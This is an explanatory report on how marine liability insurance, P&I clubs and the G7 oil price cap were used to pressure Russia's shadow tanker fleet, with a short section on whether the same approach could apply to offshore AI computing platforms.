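# Insurance as a Means of Enforcement: The Russian Shadow Fleet and the Case of Offshore Computing

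## Ship liability insurance, the oil price cap and the shadow fleet

The Russian shadow fleet is a loose group of several hundred tankers, most of them old, that carry Russian oil and have no owner, manager, flag or insurer in the countries that sanction the trade. It grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia forbade their firms to insure, carry or finance seaborne Russian oil unless it sold at or below a set price. Insurance looked like a good means of enforcement because almost every large merchant ship bought its liability cover from a small group of insurers, most of them in those same countries. The price cap has since been an unusually large test of whether governments can control an activity at sea by controlling who may insure it. The same question arises for large data centers placed at sea to escape regulators on land, though these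 barely exist yet.

### What a shipowner insures

A merchant ship usually sails under several insurance policies. Hull and machinery insurance pays the owner if the ship is damaged or sinks. Cargo insurance protects whoever owns the goods on board. War-risk insurance covers mines, missiles, seizure and similar risks that the ordinary policies exclude, and its price can jump within days when a stretch of sea becomes dangerous.

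Protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance covers a shipowner's liability to others for harm such as oil on a beach, a wreck in a shipping channel, an injured sailor or a broken pier. If an owner without P&I cover spills a cargo of crude, fishermen and taxpayers may have to pay for the damage, whereas the loss of a ship without hull cover falls on the owner alone. Governments therefore care more about P&I insurance than about the other policies, and treaties make parts of it compulsory and require certificates to prove it.

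Most P&I insurance comes from P&I clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. Members pay a contribution at the start of the year, and many clubs can charge them more after a run of bad claims, so each owner has some stake in how carefully the other members run their ships. The twelve clubs in the International Group share large claims and together cover close to nine tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The Group also buys reinsurance, which is insurance for an insurer's own large losses. A bad tanker spill can cost more than a billion dollars. An insurer with little capital and no reinsurance can still issue a policy for a tanker, but it may be unable to pay a claim of that size.

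Several governments share authority over a ship. A tanker registered in Gabon, for example, might load at Primorsk, near St Petersburg, pass Denmark and unload in India. Gabon is the flag state, which registers the ship, issues its papers and has the main authority over it on the high seas. Russia and India are port states, and either may inspect the ship or turn it away. Denmark is a coastal state, meaning that the ship passes through its waters. It has the least power of the four because foreign ships have a right of passage even close to shore.

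Sanctions, by contrast, apply wherever the ship is. Designation means putting a named ship, firm or person on a sanctions list. A ship that the EU designates loses access to EU ports and to maritime services from EU firms, including insurance and reinsurance, according to PortNews' *EU confirms insurers can pay third-party claims*.

### The price cap and what followed

The G7 wanted the price cap to reduce Russia's oil revenue but also to keep Russia exporting, because the sudden loss of so large a supplier would have raised prices for everyone. A full ban on serving Russian oil would have put those exports at risk, so the cap let Western firms keep serving the trade if the oil sold at or below a set price, with signed statements along the supply chain as evidence. According to Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade*, governments chose the first price levels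 to cut Russia's revenue while staying above its marginal cost of production, so that each barrel was still worth selling. They worked through insurers and shippers because they could give orders to an insurer in London or a tanker owner in Athens, but not to a Russian oil producer or an Indian refinery. Brookings also notes that firms in the coalition held a near-monopoly on many shipping services, especially insurance. This made insurance an enforcement chokepoint, meaning a service that a trade cannot easily do without and that few suppliers provide.

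The main events since then:

- September 2022: G7 finance ministers agreed on the principle of a cap.
- 5 December 2022: the cap on crude oil took effect at $60 a barrel. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023.
- June 2024: the EU began to list individual ships, in its 14th package of sanctions.
- January 2025: the US Treasury designated about 180 vessels in one day, along with oil companies and traders.
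- Late 2025 and early 2026: shadow tankers moved to the Russian flag in growing numbers. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the London defence institute, puts this down to a shrinking choice of flags, as foreign registries turned the ships away and detentions made false flags riskier.
- January and February 2026: the US Coast Guard seized several Russian shadow tankers in international waters for carrying Venezuelan and Iranian oil. By then several European states had also begun to check tankers' insurance in the Baltic and the North Sea, according to PISM's *Russia’s Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.
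- March 2026: during the war with Iran, the United States suspended for about a month some of its restrictions on Russian oil already aboard tankers.
- July 2026: the EU approved its 21st package, with another 41 vessels, as Schuler (2026), in *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*, reported.
- 18 September 2026: President Trump signed the Graham Act, which provided for tariffs of up to 500% on Russian goods. In November he waived the new measures two days before they were due to start, though older sanctions stayed in force, as explained in Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026).
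- 9 October 2026: the US Treasury licensed trade in Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US eases Russian diesel sanctions after Trump-Putin deal*.
- 16 November 2026: the EU listed 113 more people and entities. PortNews' *EU sanctions tanker owners and managers tied to Russian oil trade* names among them an insurer, JSC Balance Insurance, which had covered a tanker already under EU restrictions.
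- 23 November 2026: the European Commission proposed to ban every tanker with insurance from Russia. All 27 member states have to agree, and the Commission did not specify how it would enforce the ban, according to PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026).
- 4 December 2026: officials from about 40 countries met in Paris and promised more boardings. France's foreign minister put the number of inspections so far at 18, in The National's *Paris summit puts Russian ships on notice of boardings* (2026). The governments are also discussing a group to monitor ships' insurance status, which could trigger a boarding, according to an Associated Press report, WSOC-TV's *European diplomats vow a tougher clampdown on Russia’s shadow fleet*.

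The target of enforcement changed over these four years. In 2022 governments imposed rules on their own insurers based on the price of a cargo. From 2024 the EU targeted particular ships, whoever insured them, and by the end of 2026 it had begun to target the replacement insurers. This is roughly the sequence one would expect if many tankers had found a way to sail without Western cover, meaning P&I insurance from the International Group or from another insurer in a price-cap country. Meanwhile, the United States had started to loosen some of its own measures, so by late 2026 the coalition's policies were diverging.

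### How large the shadow fleet is

Published counts run from under 200 ships to more than 1,000, and most of the disagreement comes from what people choose to count.

KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, uses the strictest of the common tests for whether a tanker belongs to the shadow fleet. In its *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker Jul26* (2026), a tanker qualifies if its registered owner, manager and flag all lack a link to the G7 and its allies and it has no P&I insurance from the International Group. A Greek-owned tanker with Russian insurance is therefore excluded. KSE then counts the qualifying tankers that carried Russian oil in a given month.

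Shipbrokers and tracking firms often use a broader definition that includes tankers carrying any sanctioned oil, whether Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan. The same ship may carry oil from two of these countries in one year, so it is hard to say how much of such a total is Russian. Official lists include only ships that a government has sanctioned. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock et al., 2026) combines the lists of the EU and five countries. Press reports sometimes give a share of the world fleet instead, as in Ukrinform's *About 17% of world's tankers belong to Russia's shadow fleet*, which relays a New York Times article. The number of ships in that 17% depends on the minimum size at which a vessel is counted as a tanker. The monthly figure in the first row below is from KSE, as reported in *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) on the ship-tracking website FleetLeaks.

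| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute, via FleetLeaks | Shadow tankers carrying Russian oil in August 2026 | 166 |
| Dodonov and colleagues | Tankers on at least one of six sanctions lists | 621 |
| Dodonov and colleagues | Those of the 621 that loaded Russian oil in December 2025 | 140 |
| PortNews | Ships on the EU's list on 23 July 2026 | 673 |
| PISM | Tankers "without reliable insurance", May 2026 | over 700 |
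| Ukrinform | Share of the world's tankers | about 17% |

The two figures from Dodonov and colleagues account for much of the spread. Fewer than a quarter of the listed tankers loaded Russian oil in December 2025. Some of the rest were presumably still at sea with an earlier cargo, since a round trip from the Baltic to India takes a couple of months. Others may have been idle, in another trade or headed for scrap. A monthly count therefore misses ships that work for Russia all year, while a sanctions list still includes ships that have stopped.

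In December 2023 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, defined the shadow fleet as ships engaged in illegal operations, such as evading sanctions or safety rules. KSE's test does not require illegality, so it includes a Chinese-owned tanker with Chinese insurance that takes Russian crude to China, even though that tanker may have broken no law that binds it. Calling the whole fleet illegal, as politicians tend to, assumes that the price cap applied to ships that the governments imposing it had no power over.

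The share of oil that shadow tankers carry matters more than the number of hulls for judging what insurance can do. Shadow tankers carried 70% of Russia's seaborne crude in May 2026 but only 27% of its refined products, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker JUN26* (2026). Dodonov and colleagues found a similar split in insurance, with tankers under International Group cover still carrying 20% of the crude and 74% of the products in January 2026. Any account of why owners gave up Western cover has to explain why most of Russia's crude had left Western insurers by then but most of its diesel and fuel oil had not.

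Estimates of the shadow fleet's share of Russia's oil exports also vary. At the Paris meeting, the French defence minister said the shadow fleet carries 80% of them, WSOC-TV reported. KSE Institute found that ships on the EU's list carried 48% of exports in June 2026 and 89% of shadow volumes, which implies that the whole shadow fleet carried about 54% of exports. The minister's figure is close to the share of crude that sailed without International Group cover in January, so she may have meant crude.

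### Computing at sea, and what the tanker evidence has to settle

An offshore computing platform is a ship, barge, or fixed or floating structure at sea that houses a data center. A few companies have put small ones afloat, mostly in or near harbours, for reasons such as cooling water and scarce land. The case considered here is instead a platform large enough to train or run advanced AI systems, placed offshore so that no strict regulator has authority over it. Its owner could register it in a permissive flag state and moor it well away from any government that wanted to inspect the machines, limit their use or tax the income.

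A regulator in that position might well think of insurance. The platform would be expensive and exposed to harsh conditions, and lenders would want its hardware insured. It could break loose, foul a cable, leak fuel or hurt its crew, so it would carry liabilities much like a ship's. Marine insurers already use specialists and inspections, and they routinely ask for certificates. If governments told insurers to cover only platforms that met certain rules on computing, the insurers could in principle check compliance far from shore, where the regulator has no officers. This would apply the logic of the oil price cap to computing, and how far the tanker evidence supports it depends on three questions.

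To withhold insurance, governments need authority over enough of the insurers, and the insurers need a way to tell forbidden customers from permitted ones. The International Group's market share in 2022 met the first condition about as well as any industry could. The second was harder to meet, because insurers know a lot about a ship's condition but very little about the price paid for its oil. An insurer asked to vouch for what runs on an offshore platform's chips would have a similar difficulty.

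A customer who loses insurance might turn to a state-backed insurer, a small foreign one or a forged certificate, or go without insurance altogether. The alternative can be worse than the original cover as long as it satisfies whoever asks to see the papers, which for a tanker means flag states, ports and oil buyers. A moored computing platform would have fewer parties to satisfy, though its lenders might still require insurance.

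Withholding insurance works as enforcement only if it changes conduct. A tanker owner who loses Western cover and continues with a Russian policy has only changed insurers, and Russia still sells its oil. The price cap worked to the extent that it reduced Russia's earnings per barrel, through lower prices or higher costs. Measuring that effect requires separating it from swings in the world oil price and from later sanctions on ships and companies. For offshore computing, the comparable outcome would be an operator who follows the rules, or never goes to sea, because insurance that doesn't require compliance is too expensive or too weak to secure financing.

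## How proof of insurance lets a ship trade

Port officials check a visiting tanker's certificate because they have no practical way to find out whether its insurer would pay for a spill. A government issues the certificate based on a letter from the insurer. A ship needs both documents to trade normally, so anyone who can withhold either one has some power over the ship.

### From the owner's application to the port

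Suppose an owner in Athens has registered a crude tanker in Liberia and agreed to deliver crude to Rotterdam. The ship has a gross tonnage of 60,000, a measure of enclosed volume rather than weight, and could carry roughly 100,000 tons of oil.

The owner first applies to a P&I club, usually through a broker. The club's underwriters look at the owner's claims record, the ship's age and flag, and its standing with a classification society, a private body that surveys a ship's structure and machinery. They may send their own surveyor to an older ship. *Oil Spill Insurance and the Shadow Fleet* (Hilgenstock, Kravtsev and Pavytska, 2025) points out that a ship that fails its classification survey can lose its P&I cover too. A refusal matters little if another club will take the ship. If every club in the International Group refuses, the owner has to look outside it, where cover on the same terms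 is hard to find.

If the club accepts the ship, it issues a certificate of entry that states the terms of the insurance. According to *An eye on P&I*, a podcast from the insurance broker Marsh, the certificate does not guarantee that the club will pay a claim. Governments therefore want a firmer assurance, called a blue card, and the club issues one for each treaty that applies to the ship.

A shipowner needs a blue card or an equivalent guarantee to get a certificate under the Civil Liability Convention, the main treaty on tanker spills. By issuing the card, the club takes on a duty to people it has no contract with, because the convention lets spill victims claim directly from the insurer. The insurer cannot refuse a claim on the grounds that the owner broke the terms of the policy or stopped paying for it, though it can refuse if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct. If the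 insurer cancels the policy early, its cover must continue for three months after it notifies the state that issued the certificate, unless that state withdraws the certificate or issues a new one.

Next the Liberian registry checks the blue cards and issues the certificates. If the cards come from a Group club, the registry looks them up on the club's website. The certificates usually last a year. In a notice carried by Marine Link in 2017, the Danish Maritime Authority told owners to renew them when the underlying insurance expires and warned that ships must not operate without valid certificates. Most P&I policies run from 20 February, so much of the paperwork is due at the same time. Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast* describes clubs issuing blue cards for most of the world fleet, by tonnage, at noon on renewal day. An owner whom the registry turns down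 can change insurers or flags. Either takes time, and the owner still has to pay the crew and lenders while the ship waits.

The tanker's agent sends the certificates to Rotterdam before the ship arrives, and Dutch inspectors can ask to see them on board. They check that the papers are current and belong to this ship, but they don't normally audit the insurer. Refusal costs the most at this point because the ship is already loaded. The owner loses earnings for each day of delay and may be in breach of contract with the charterer, the company that hired the ship, while the refinery waits for its oil. The United States has a separate system for oil pollution, which requires a certificate of financial responsibility that the clubs do not issue, so an owner who trades there needs another guarantor.

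Private companies often ask for more than governments do. Oil companies' charters commonly require the ship to be in a Group club and have $1 billion of pollution cover, and banks make P&I insurance a condition of a ship mortgage. An owner can meet the Liberian registry's insurance requirements and still find that no major oil company will hire the ship.

### Which ships need a certificate, and for how much

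Three treaties and one EU directive matter most for a tanker. The treaties express their limits in special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, which has been worth between about $1.30 and $1.45 in recent years. The last column below shows the insurance each instrument requires for the 60,000-ton tanker.

| Instrument | Ships that must have insurance | What the insurance is for | Amount for this tanker |
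|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | Ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk as cargo | Oil pollution from tankers | 39.2m SDR |
| 2001 Bunkers Convention | Ships over 1,000 gross tonnage | Spills of a ship's own fuel, where the Civil Liability Convention does not apply | Up to 32.0m SDR |
| 2007 Nairobi Wreck Removal Convention | Ships of 300 gross tonnage and above | Locating, marking and removing a wreck | Up to 32.0m SDR |
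| EU Directive 2009/20/EC | Ships of 300 gross tonnage and above that fly an EU flag or enter an EU port | Most claims against a shipowner, including injury and damage to property | 32.0m SDR for property, 64.0m for death and injury |

The Civil Liability Convention limits the owner's liability to 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tonnage, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. It covers only persistent oil, such as crude and heavy fuel oil, so a tanker carrying only gasoline doesn't need a certificate under this treaty, though it still needs certificates under the Bunkers and Nairobi conventions. Those two conventions use the limits set by the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, a general treaty that lets shipowners cap what they owe after an accident.

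A state that has joined the Civil Liability Convention must also demand proof of insurance from foreign tankers that use its ports, even if their flag states never joined. The owner of such a tanker can get a certificate from any state that has joined.

Under the EU directive, the insurer's own certificate is enough, and the flag state doesn't have to issue one. If a ship has no certificate, the port can order it to leave, and all other EU countries must then bar the ship from their ports until the owner produces one.

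For this tanker, a certificate under the Civil Liability Convention is proof of a little over $50 million in cover. According to Hilgenstock and colleagues, a club in the International Group covers oil pollution up to $1 billion per ship per incident, including clean-up costs and fines. The certificate is therefore proof of only about a twentieth of that cover.

Companies that receive oil by sea finance the International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which give spill victims in member countries a second source of money. The Funds raise the total available for one spill to 203 million SDR, or to 750 million SDR in countries that have joined the top tier. They can also pay when the owner and insurer do not, so oil importers bear part of the cost of bad insurance.

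Registries will soon have more insurers to judge. A further treaty, on hazardous and noxious substances, should come into force in November 2027 and will require certificates for an estimated 65,000 ships, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry.

### How the clubs pay a large claim

The International Group arranges its cover in layers. UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025) reports the Group's figures for the policy year that began on 20 February 2026. The club that insured the ship pays the first $10 million of a claim, and all twelve clubs share the next $90 million through their pool. Three layers of joint reinsurance then cover the claim from $100 million up to $2.35 billion. A further $1 billion of reinsurance, called the Collective Overspill, takes the total to $3.35 billion.

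Suppose the tanker drifts into a bridge and the claims come to $500 million, the first large loss of the year. The $400 million above the first $100 million falls within the lowest layer of reinsurance, which covers losses up to $750 million. Reinsurers on the open market cover 72.5% of that layer, and four privately negotiated contracts cover the rest. The clubs keep some of the layer's risk through Hydra, a Bermuda insurance company they own, which pays the first $103.6 million a year of the open-market share.

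| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The owner's club | $10m |
| All twelve clubs, through the pool | $90m |
| Hydra | $103.6m |
| Reinsurers on the open market | $186.4m |
| Reinsurers under the four private contracts | $110m |

The clubs and Hydra, the company they own, thus bear about $204 million, or two fifths. If earlier accidents that year had already used up Hydra's share, outside reinsurers would pay the full $400 million above the pool. Hydra also reinsures the upper part of the pool. In the 2024/25 policy year it covered the pool from $30 million up, with a ring-fenced account for each club, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs. The clubs use Hydra to keep premium that would otherwise go to commercial reinsurers.

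A $500 million oil spill would pass through the same layers, but cover for oil pollution is limited to $1 billion. An owner facing $1.5 billion in claims would be fully covered for a broken bridge but $500 million short for an oil spill. Cover for war risks is also more limited. Reinsurers exclude the waters around Russia and Ukraine from the Group's extra war cover, and the Group has bought $125 million of separate cover to fill part of the gap.

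If a claim went above $3.35 billion, or if reinsurers failed to pay, the clubs would have to cover the shortfall and could charge their members an "overspill call". Club rules cap this charge for each ship at 2.5% of an older liability limit, or roughly $300,000 for the 60,000-ton tanker.

No club has yet had to make such a call, but the container ship *Dali* brought the Group closer to one than any ship before it. The *Dali* hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, and *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the clubs now expect the claim to cost over $2.8 billion. The main reinsurance for that year stopped at $2.1 billion, so the claim has used about $700 million of the overspill cover, which nobody had drawn on before. About $300 million of that cover is left.

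One reinsurer at first declined to pay $180 million of it. The clubs advanced the money until the reinsurer agreed to pay, which they could afford to do because they hold about $6.8 billion in combined free reserves. A small insurer in the same position would have had to make the claimants wait for its reinsurer. In Intelligent Insurer's *The Dali claim showed just how resilient the re/insurance is* (2026), the reinsurance broker Matt Jenkins took the episode as proof that the system is resilient. He has an interest in saying so, but the payments so far support his view.

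### The flag state judges the insurer

Flag states have little to do when a blue card comes from a Group club. IMO's *Circular Letter No.3464* (2014) advises them to accept it if they can verify it on the club's website. For any other insurer they should check that it has the money to pay, and the circular lists what they may ask for:

1. Proof of solvency, such as audited accounts for the past three years.
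2. Approval from the relevant authority to do insurance business in its country.
3. Proof of reinsurance for claims under the treaty.
4. A guarantee from the insurer, and from its parent company if it has one, that it will pay up to the treaty's limit.
5. A statement that the cover includes liability arising from terrorism.
6. The rating of the insurer or its reinsurers by an independent, internationally recognised agency.

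These are sensible things to ask for, but the circular sets no minimum rating or capital, and states may ignore the list. In 2024 the IMO replaced the circular with a longer version that also has criteria for the certificates, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 111th session (LEG 111), 22-26 April 2024* (2024). The new version is still guidance, and Panama Ship Registry's *MMC 202* (2026), a circular from one of the world's largest registries, cites it "Only as Recommendation". IUMI's *Revised IMO guidelines for accepting insurance certificates* (2024), from the international association of marine insurers, reports that the working group on the revision had found many flag states unaware of what the treaties required of them.

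Members of the Civil Liability Convention must accept one another's certificates, so other governments have to rely on the flag state's checks. A state that doubts an insurer's finances may ask the issuing state for consultations, but the treaty gives it no stronger remedy. The flag state has little to gain from turning away a doubtful insurer, because it would lose the ship's fees and any spill will probably be on another country's coast.

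An accident in Türkiye in December 2024 shows how this can go wrong. The *Amnah*, a container ship registered in the Comoros, sank at its berth in Ambarlı, near Istanbul, because the crew had miscalculated its stability. It had a Bunkers Convention certificate from the Comoros, based on a policy from a company in Chile. The harbour master's office had looked up the policy on the company's website and found it valid. After the sinking, the company did not reply for three days, then denied the policy and paid nothing. The port operator had to remove the ship with its own resources, according to Türkiye's *Insurer's liabilities and verification of insurance policies* (2026), a paper for the IMO's Legal Committee. Everyone who checked the ship had followed the usual procedure, but the website check failed because it relied on the same company that later denied the policy.

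It is hard to say how common this is. In 2021 the IOPC Funds gave the IMO a review of 147 incidents, and in 44 of them (30%) the ship had no insurer or nobody had identified one, according to IUMI (2026). The review was about problems with insurers outside the International Group, so the figure should not be read as a rate for shipping in general.

Türkiye asked the IMO to consider a shared section in its database where states could post the insurers they trust. In April 2026 a working group declined to back the idea and preferred that states exchange their experiences voluntarily. Türkiye also wants insurers from outside the Group to register with its maritime authority before it accepts their cover for foreign ships. A port state can set this condition because ship operators want to use its ports. The insurers would have to show, among other things, that they have reinsurance, a credit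 rating and a local representative.

### Why few insurers can match the clubs

Hilgenstock and colleagues checked the published lists of 15 ship registries and found 141 insurers that at least one registry recognised. Twelve were the Group's clubs, and 65 were companies outside the countries that apply the price cap. In early 2025, dozens of insurers beyond the coalition's control could in principle supply the proof of insurance that a flag state requires, but very few of them could pay a billion-dollar claim.

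The Group's size helps keep its reinsurance cheap. For 2026/27, the owner of a crude tanker pays $0.5758 per gross ton, or about $34,500 a year for the 60,000-ton ship, on top of what the club charges for its own share of the risk. This buys a share in reinsurance that runs into billions of dollars. The price can be so low because most of the world's fleet contributes and very few ships have an accident that large. A new insurer with fifty tankers would face nearly the same worst case from any one of them, with a tiny fraction of the income.

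A newcomer's other obstacle is its lack of reserves. The twelve clubs lost about $250 million on underwriting in 2025-26 and made about $1,125 million on their investments, according to Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026). They can therefore charge members less than the insurance costs and cover the difference with returns on reserves that took decades to build. A newcomer without such reserves would have to charge more for weaker cover, though it could rely on a government's credit, as Russian insurers have done through a state reinsurer.

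The insurer's reputation matters too, especially after an accident. A claimant can have a court arrest the ship until someone puts up security for the claim. Claimants will often accept a letter of undertaking from a Group club, which quickly frees the ship. An owner with an unfamiliar insurer may have to find a bank guarantee, and the ship earns nothing in the meantime.

All of this applies less to small ships. Hilgenstock and colleagues found Group insurance on only 29.1% of tankers below 10,000 deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry), against 82.7% of larger ones. A small coastal tanker can do less damage, so a local insurer can take on the risk. The clubs' near-monopoly is in full cover for large ships, which carry most crude exports. The claim that insurance was a chokepoint holds for that cover, but it is much weaker for the certificate, which an owner can get with far less insurance.

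If governments order the clubs to drop a ship, the owner loses full cover but may still get a certificate through another insurer. For now, the coalition firmly controls access to full cover because it also has authority over reinsurers such as AXA XL, which leads the Group's programme.

China may become the first country outside the coalition to have a club in the pool. The China Shipowners Mutual Assurance Association, which dates from 1984 and insures 2,199 ships, applied in October 2026 to become the Group's thirteenth club, according to PortNews' *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group's 13th club* (2026). It already has commercial relationships with six of the existing clubs. If the Group admits it, the coalition would have to deal with a member whose government does not apply the price cap.

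## How the price cap made insurers police the price of oil

In 2022 the coalition had authority over nearly all the insurers that could give a large tanker full cover. The EU at first planned a ban that would apply whatever the price of the oil. Its sixth sanctions package, adopted in June, forbade EU firms to insure or finance shipments of Russian oil to countries outside the EU after a wind-down period ended on 5 December. To comply, an insurer needed to know only whether a cargo was Russian, which it could usually tell from where the ship had loaded.

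The EU softened the ban before it took full effect. The US government feared a jump in oil prices, and Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, promoted the cap as a substitute for a full ban, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Moves Closer to a Full Ban on Russian Oil Shipping Services* (2026). Ben McWilliams of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, blames the failure of the full ban on lukewarm support from the Biden administration and tight energy markets, as quoted in Liboreiro's *Why the EU wants to end the price cap on Russian oil*. On 2 September 2022 the G7 agreed to ban services for Russian seaborne oil unless buyers paid no more than a set price, according to UNN's *EU lowers price cap on Russian oil*. The EU wrote the same exception into its own law that October.

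This compromise made insurers' job harder because they now had to know what someone had paid for the oil, which a P&I club ordinarily has no reason to ask.

### A ban with an exception

The British rules are a good example of the design. OFSI, the UK Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, explains them in detail in its *UK Maritime Services Ban and Oil Price Cap Industry Guidance*. The rules bar anyone in the UK, and any British person or company anywhere, from shipping Russian oil from Russia to a third country or between third countries, and from providing finance, insurance or brokering to anyone who does. A general licence, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions, allows all of this if the oil sells at or below the cap. A London club that insures a tanker carrying Russian crude is therefore breaking the law unless it meets the licence's conditions, including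 the paperwork.

The American ban has the same structure. It covers trading, finance, shipping, insurance and reinsurance, flagging and customs brokering, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The British ban leaves out flagging and the sale of fuel to the ship. The UK and its partners also exempt intermediary banks that only process payments, although those payments might reveal the real price of a cargo.

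The cap applies only to the price of the oil, not to freight or insurance. It applies from when the ship loads until the cargo clears customs in a third country, and the latest sale in that period must comply. If a trader buys oil at $59 and resells it at $70 while it is at sea, the ship's insurer is in breach of a $60 cap, even though the first sale complied. Once a refinery in India has turned the crude into diesel, the cap no longer applies.

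The licence doesn't cover designated ships or services for designated companies, so a British club can't insure a designated tanker, however low the price of its oil. An exception for emergencies allows a British firm to help with an oil spill from any tanker, provided that it tells OFSI within five days.

### Who sees the price

The coalition had the firms that know the price sign a statement and pass it to those that don't. OFSI sorts the firms in a shipment into four tiers by their access to the price.

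| Tier | Who is in it | What they know about the price | What they must obtain or provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exporters, importers, refiners, traders, commodity brokers | They see it in the ordinary course of business | A signed attestation to their customers, and a record of freight, insurance and other costs |
| 2 | Charterers, ship agents, customs brokers, banks that finance the cargo | They deal with people who know it | An attestation before loading, which they pass on |
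| 3A | Shipowners, ship managers, P&I clubs, hull and cargo insurers, insurance brokers | Little or nothing | A first attestation before the contract starts, then one for each voyage within 30 days of loading |
| 3B | Reinsurers, reinsurance brokers, banks that make general loans | Little or nothing | One attestation before the contract starts |

For insurers, the first attestation can be a clause in the policy. Standard clauses from the Lloyd's market suspend cover for any activity that breaches sanctions, and OFSI accepts similar wording. A reinsurer may need only such a clause, so the company at the top of the Group's reinsurance programme could share the risk of a Russian cargo without learning that the voyage had taken place.

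OFSI's model form allows the statement that reaches an insurer to contain little information. The signatory can confirm that it holds price information or, if it could not practicably get any, that it holds a signed attestation from someone else. A club that signs for its reinsurer may therefore be confirming only that it has an attestation from the shipowner, who has one from the charterer.

Each firm has to keep records for at least four years after the end of the year in which it made them. These records include the dates and value of the contract, the names of the supplier and the recipient, and copies of the attestations. British traders must also report each contract to OFSI within 40 days. If the trader is foreign and has no such duty, a British firm that takes an attestation directly from it must instead report the contract within 60 days.

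An insurer has some protection if a customer lies to it. OFSI says it does not expect to act against a firm that followed the attestation process and made appropriate checks, even if the statement turns out to be false, and that it would pursue whoever falsified it. This does not give the firm immunity. UK civil penalties are based on strict liability, so OFSI can fine a firm that did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. OFSI also does not specify which checks are appropriate, so a club can only guess beforehand how much checking it has to do.

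Under the first version of the rules, one statement from the shipowner could cover a whole policy year, during which a tanker might carry half a dozen Russian cargoes, each at a different price. OFAC (2023), the US Treasury's sanctions office, tightened its guidance on 20 December 2023, and the EU followed in February 2024, according to West P&I's *Price Cap on Crude and Petroleum Cargoes from Russia*, a notice from one of the Group's clubs. The coalition now requires owners to send their club an attestation for every voyage. Transferring oil to another ship at sea counts as the start of a second voyage and requires new paperwork.

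The other change concerned freight and similar costs, which the cap leaves out. A seller could therefore invoice the oil at $59 and recover the rest through an inflated shipping bill. Traders now have to itemise these costs and hand over the breakdown within 30 days if a charterer, owner or insurer further down the chain asks for it.

### One false attestation

Suppose the 60,000-ton tanker from Athens loads about 730,000 barrels of crude at Primorsk in April 2024, bound for a refinery in India. A trading company in Dubai bought the cargo at $80 a barrel but attests that it paid $59. Across the cargo, the difference is about $15 million.

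The trader gives its attestation to the charterer before loading. The charterer gives one to the shipowner, who sends one to the club. The club's attestation is due within 30 days of loading, and by then the ship may be most of the way to India. The reinsurers don't receive one, because the clause in their contract counts as their attestation.

Anyone in the chain could compare the $59 with published prices. The Maritime Executive's *International Group* uses almost the same example and notes that the main Russian grades were then averaging above $80. A low figure doesn't prove a lie, though, because Russian oil often sells at a discount and the parties may have fixed the price weeks earlier. An insurer with doubts can ask questions, but it has no clear standard for when to be satisfied. Some G7 insurers therefore turned down Russian cargoes even when the papers looked right.

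A more careful trader would make the invoice agree with the attestation by paying the exporter's company $59 a barrel for the oil and another company under the same control $21 a barrel for "freight and services". The itemised costs are meant to expose this trick, and the shipowner is in the best position to spot it. If the breakdown shows $20 million for freight and the owner received $5 million, someone else has kept the other $15 million. But the owner sees the breakdown only if he asks for it, and asking could lose him a profitable voyage. The club can ask too, but it doesn't normally know what the owner earned. The trader may also give either of them a second false document.

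Governments have better tools because they can demand records from every firm under their authority and compare them, whereas each firm sees only its own contracts. West P&I notes that national authorities in the EU can ask any firm in the chain for the itemised costs at any time. But those authorities can't compel the Dubai trader to answer. If a foreign firm withholds documents, OFSI can pass information about it to the Foreign Office, which can sanction the firm, though the trader can presumably set up another company.

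If the club does discover the lie two days after the ship leaves Primorsk, it must withdraw cover. A club subject to UK or US law must also tell the authorities. OFSI does not think it reasonable to cancel insurance while a loaded tanker is at sea, because the ship might then spill its cargo uninsured. A ship near its port of origin should normally turn back, but if that port is in Russia, OFSI instructs it to continue to its destination and lose its cover there. The refinery gets its oil and the exporter keeps the $80. The owner is penalised on later voyages, when it needs a new insurer.

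The process can therefore catch a careless trader, or one who needs to keep dealing with Western firms. It is much weaker against a disposable company based outside the coalition, which is the kind a dishonest exporter would choose.

### What the clubs told Parliament

The clubs made much the same complaint publicly in March 2024, when the International Group of P&I Clubs (2024) sent written evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into whether Britain's financial sanctions on Russia were working. The Group called the attestation process "a flawed regime" and the trader's initial statement a mere self-declaration. It said neither the clubs nor their members could judge whether the price information was true. The new itemised costs might help, it said, but they came from the same people who supplied the price information. The Group wanted governments to scrutinise the traders more closely, and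 said its clubs had no police powers and should not become an extended arm of enforcement.

The Group estimated that about 800 tankers had already left the clubs "as a direct result" of the cap. Owners outside the G7 could legally carry Russian oil sold at any price as long as they used no G7 services, so every new duty on Western firms gave them another reason to leave. The Group concluded that the cap "appears increasingly unenforceable" as ships and services moved beyond its reach.

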